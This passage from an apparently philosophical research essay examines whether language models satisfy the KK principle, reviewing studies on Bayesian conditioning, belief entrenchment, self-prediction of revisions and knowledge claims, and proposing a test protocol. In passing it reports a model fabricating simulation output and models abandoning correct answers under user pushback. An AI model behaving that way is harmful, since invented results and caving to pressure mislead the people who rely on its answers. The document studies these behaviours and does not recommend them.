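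Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, help explain the variation. They invented families of proteins and laboratory tests, gave models all the necessary probabilities, and asked after each test result which of eight families a sample belonged to. The models' answers were far from the correct probabilities without written reasoning, but with it the newer models were almost exactly right, and Gemma-4-31B identified the proteins as well as an ideal reasoner did. On a harder version that required a computer simulation, Gemini-2.5-Pro succeeded when it could run code but otherwise made up the simulation's output.

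So some models can condition correctly when a problem supplies the numbers. A question about the capital of Spain supplies none, so the model has to rely on whatever it has stored. Even perfect conditioning would not guarantee the KK principle, as the cancelled train example showed, because the principle also depends on how the model turns probabilities into a plain answer.

Another experiment by Filbry and colleagues bears more directly on the stability definition. They asked three models for the probabilities of related future events and looked for violations of basic rules of probability. For example, a film cannot be more likely to score at least 95 per cent with reviewers than to score at least 90. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, models broke the rules in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked all the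 questions in one conversation, Gemini-2.5-Pro broke them in three of the 30 scenarios and Gemma-4-31B in one.

A test of conditional belief has to use separate conversations, because within one conversation a model can make each answer consistent with its earlier ones even if the answers don't come from a single ranking. These models were least coherent across separate conversations.

### Beliefs that move without news

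Someone who updates by conditioning cannot predict which way her next update will go. If she expected further evidence to make her more confident on balance, she should be more confident already. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a test by fitting a line to many cases:

change in belief = β₁ × earlier belief + β₀ + error

For an ideal reasoner β₁ is zero. A positive value means that beliefs the model already holds strongly tend to get stronger.

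They had six models reason step by step about forecasts, contested opinions and whether a conference should accept a paper, and used another model to judge how confident each step sounded. The value was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. With no special instructions, GPT-4o scored 0.067 on contested opinions, so if it was ten points more confident at one step, it tended to move about 0.7 points further in the same direction at the next. Telling models to think critically made little difference on average.

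Errors in measuring confidence are unlikely to explain this. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) notes that such errors bias the score. If a judge happens to rate the earlier belief too high, the change that follows will look too low, so random errors push β₁ below zero. He and colleagues mostly found β₁ above zero. Their study did not systematically cover models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length.

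Agents in the plausibility model have already drawn every conclusion, so reasoning alone never changes their beliefs. An experimenter can allow for this by treating a language model's answer at the end of its reasoning as its belief. But entrenchment would help the language model keep its answers, making its beliefs appear more stable, while moving it further from the ideal of revising only when it learns something.

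Simply answering a question can also shift a model's beliefs. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row. On average, its probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Most of the drift disappeared when they first put five answers the model had given separately into the context. This method could give experimenters a steadier starting point, though a model's earlier answers may also make it less likely to revise.

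### Predicting one's own revisions

Calm Ana lacked access to her own revisions, so she did not meet the condition B^q p → KB^q p. Much of the research on introspection in models concerns their *present* states, so it bears on this condition only indirectly.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) compares what models say about whether sentences are grammatical with the probabilities they assign to those sentences. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of similar models. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) reports that models could not tell how much randomness had gone into producing their own text. Calibration research also concerns present belief, since it tests whether a model is right 80 per cent of the time when it claims 80 per cent confidence, and a perfectly calibrated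 model might be unable to predict what it would say after reading one more sentence.

Other experiments come closer. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and others trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. These models did better than different models trained to predict the same behaviour. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* objects that such an advantage may come from differences between the models rather than from introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that a model is better at modelling itself than other models are at modelling it, but says this does not show any explicit awareness of its own processing.

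This dispute matters less for the KK principle than it seems to, because the condition requires models to be right about their revisions, however they learn about them. Ana could learn from a friend that she stays calm when departure boards go blank, and she would know it as well as if she had learned it by introspection.

One test is to ask a model for a small edit to a text that would reverse its decision about that text. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) judges these edits unreliable. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that larger models succeed more often, but warns against treating this as direct access to their reasoning. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations of their own answers helped others predict the models' behaviour, and helped more than explanations by different and even stronger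 models did. These results concern conditional behaviour, which is not quite conditional belief, because editing a case is different from learning more about it.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ran the closest test in *Strangers to Themselves*. They measured how often twelve models and model settings gave up a correct answer when a user pushed back, in each subject of a general-knowledge test, and then asked each model to predict these rates. The correlations show how well different predictions identified the subjects where a model gave in most, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none.

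| Prediction | Correlation with the measured rates |
|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a description of the test | 0.03 |
| The model about AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.19 |
| The model about itself, shown the exact questions | 0.37 |
| The model about AI agents in general, shown the exact questions | 0.43 |
| The average of other models' measured rates | 0.67 |

Given only the description, models nearly always predicted that they would hardly ever give in. Seeing the questions made their predictions more accurate, but asking about AI agents in general worked at least as well. Across four kinds of behaviour, including this one, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro described themselves no more accurately than smaller models did, though the data could not rule out a small improvement. However, when models saw the exact questions, their predictions about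 giving in contained some information that other models' behaviour did not, although the researchers had not planned this comparison.

Of the conditions, a model's access to its own revisions has the least support from current evidence. Some models revise in an orderly way when they can reason within a single conversation. But in the closest thing to a direct test of access, researchers learned almost nothing from what models said about themselves based on a description. This evidence is limited because pushing back on a model is different from presenting it with a truth, and a rate for a whole subject doesn't predict what will happen to one belief.

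A model that always expects to keep its answers will sometimes be right, and this could lead to the same failure as calm Ana's. Suppose it would keep p whatever truth it learned, and believes this. If it then sees a record of all the answers it has abandoned, it may stop believing that it knew p while still believing p. Blandfort and Pawar found that showing models their measured behaviour on other subjects raised the correlation for giving in under pushback from 0.03 to 0.38, so such a record affects what models expect of themselves.

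Another problem is that training a model to predict itself can change the behaviour it is learning to predict. This happened when Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour, so the models learned something about how they had behaved before the training.

### Claims to know

No published study seems to have tested full belief by checking whether models claim to know what they assert, or whether those claims change when the models' answers change.

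The closest work tests how models judge claims in the text they read. *Belief in the Machine* (2024) found that models from that period were about 92 per cent accurate at checking statements that began with "I know", but were less likely to reject a false claim when it began that way than when it appeared without those words. They seem to have treated "know" as a sign of truth. That is part of understanding the word, but it doesn't show when a model would apply the word to itself.

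Full belief also conflicts with calibration, which developers usually want. An agent with full beliefs claims to know even the things she is wrong about, as the office worker did when nobody owned a Ford. A well-calibrated model would use "I think" for its less certain answers and "I know" only for the rest. Many of its assertions would then fail the full-belief condition, although its users would be better informed. One could respond by counting only the "I know" answers as the model's full beliefs and asking whether the KK principle holds for those.

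### Testing all three on the same questions

The experiments so far use different models and different questions, so they cannot show whether the same model meets all three conditions for the same belief. A single protocol could do this:

1. **Choose the beliefs.** Ask factual questions many times in fresh conversations, with the options rearranged. Keep the questions that the model nearly always answers correctly, and call the correct answer p. Set aside some steady wrong answers for comparison.
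2. **Record the claim to know.** In a separate copy of the conversation, ask whether the model knows that p or only thinks so.
3. **Record the prediction.** In another copy, ask whether it would still believe p if it learned q, where q is true. Ask the same about AI systems in general.
4. **Add the truth.** In a fresh copy, supply q and ask for the answer again. Then ask whether the model knows it now, and whether it knew it *before* reading q.
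5. **Vary the truth.** Repeat with r alone, with q and r in both orders, and with "q or r".

The copies are necessary because a question about knowledge can act as a challenge, much as "Are you sure?" does. The order of questions also matters. In *DERELAB* (2026), models judged whether a new premise strengthened or weakened a conclusion. One Gemma 4 model showed no confirmation bias when asked first whether the conclusion still followed, but a clear bias when asked this second.

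The wording of q needs similar care. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) compares "Here is something else you learned" with "Someone said that". Only the first presents q as something the model has learned. The experimenter should also check that the model accepts q, and should repeat step 4 without adding anything to see how often the model's answers change by chance.

| What the experimenter might find | What it would count against |
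|---|---|
| The answer depends on whether q or r came first | Orderly revision |
| The model keeps p after "q or r" and leaves r open, but drops p after r alone | Orderly revision |
| It predicts that it would keep p, then drops it, or the reverse | Access to its own revisions |
| It asserts p and denies knowing it | Full belief |
| It keeps p after q, but now says that it had not known p | The KK principle itself |

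A model's predictions about whether it will keep its answers need a suitable baseline. If it keeps 90 of 100 answers and always predicts that it will, it is right 90 times without identifying any of the ten it gives up. A better score compares how often the model predicts it will give up an answer in two groups, the answers it gives up and the answers it keeps. The experimenter should then check whether the model's predictions about itself score higher than its predictions about AI systems in general.

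The last row of the table comes closest to a direct counterexample, because it has the same pattern as calm Ana's case. It would still not be conclusive, because a model that keeps p after learning the truths in the test might drop it after learning some other truth. In that case it never knew p and was right to say that it didn't. The experimenter would therefore have to search as hard for truths that make the model drop p as for truths that make it drop only the claim to have known p. The model's own record from step 4 is a natural first choice of q for the second search, because it contains nothing about p.
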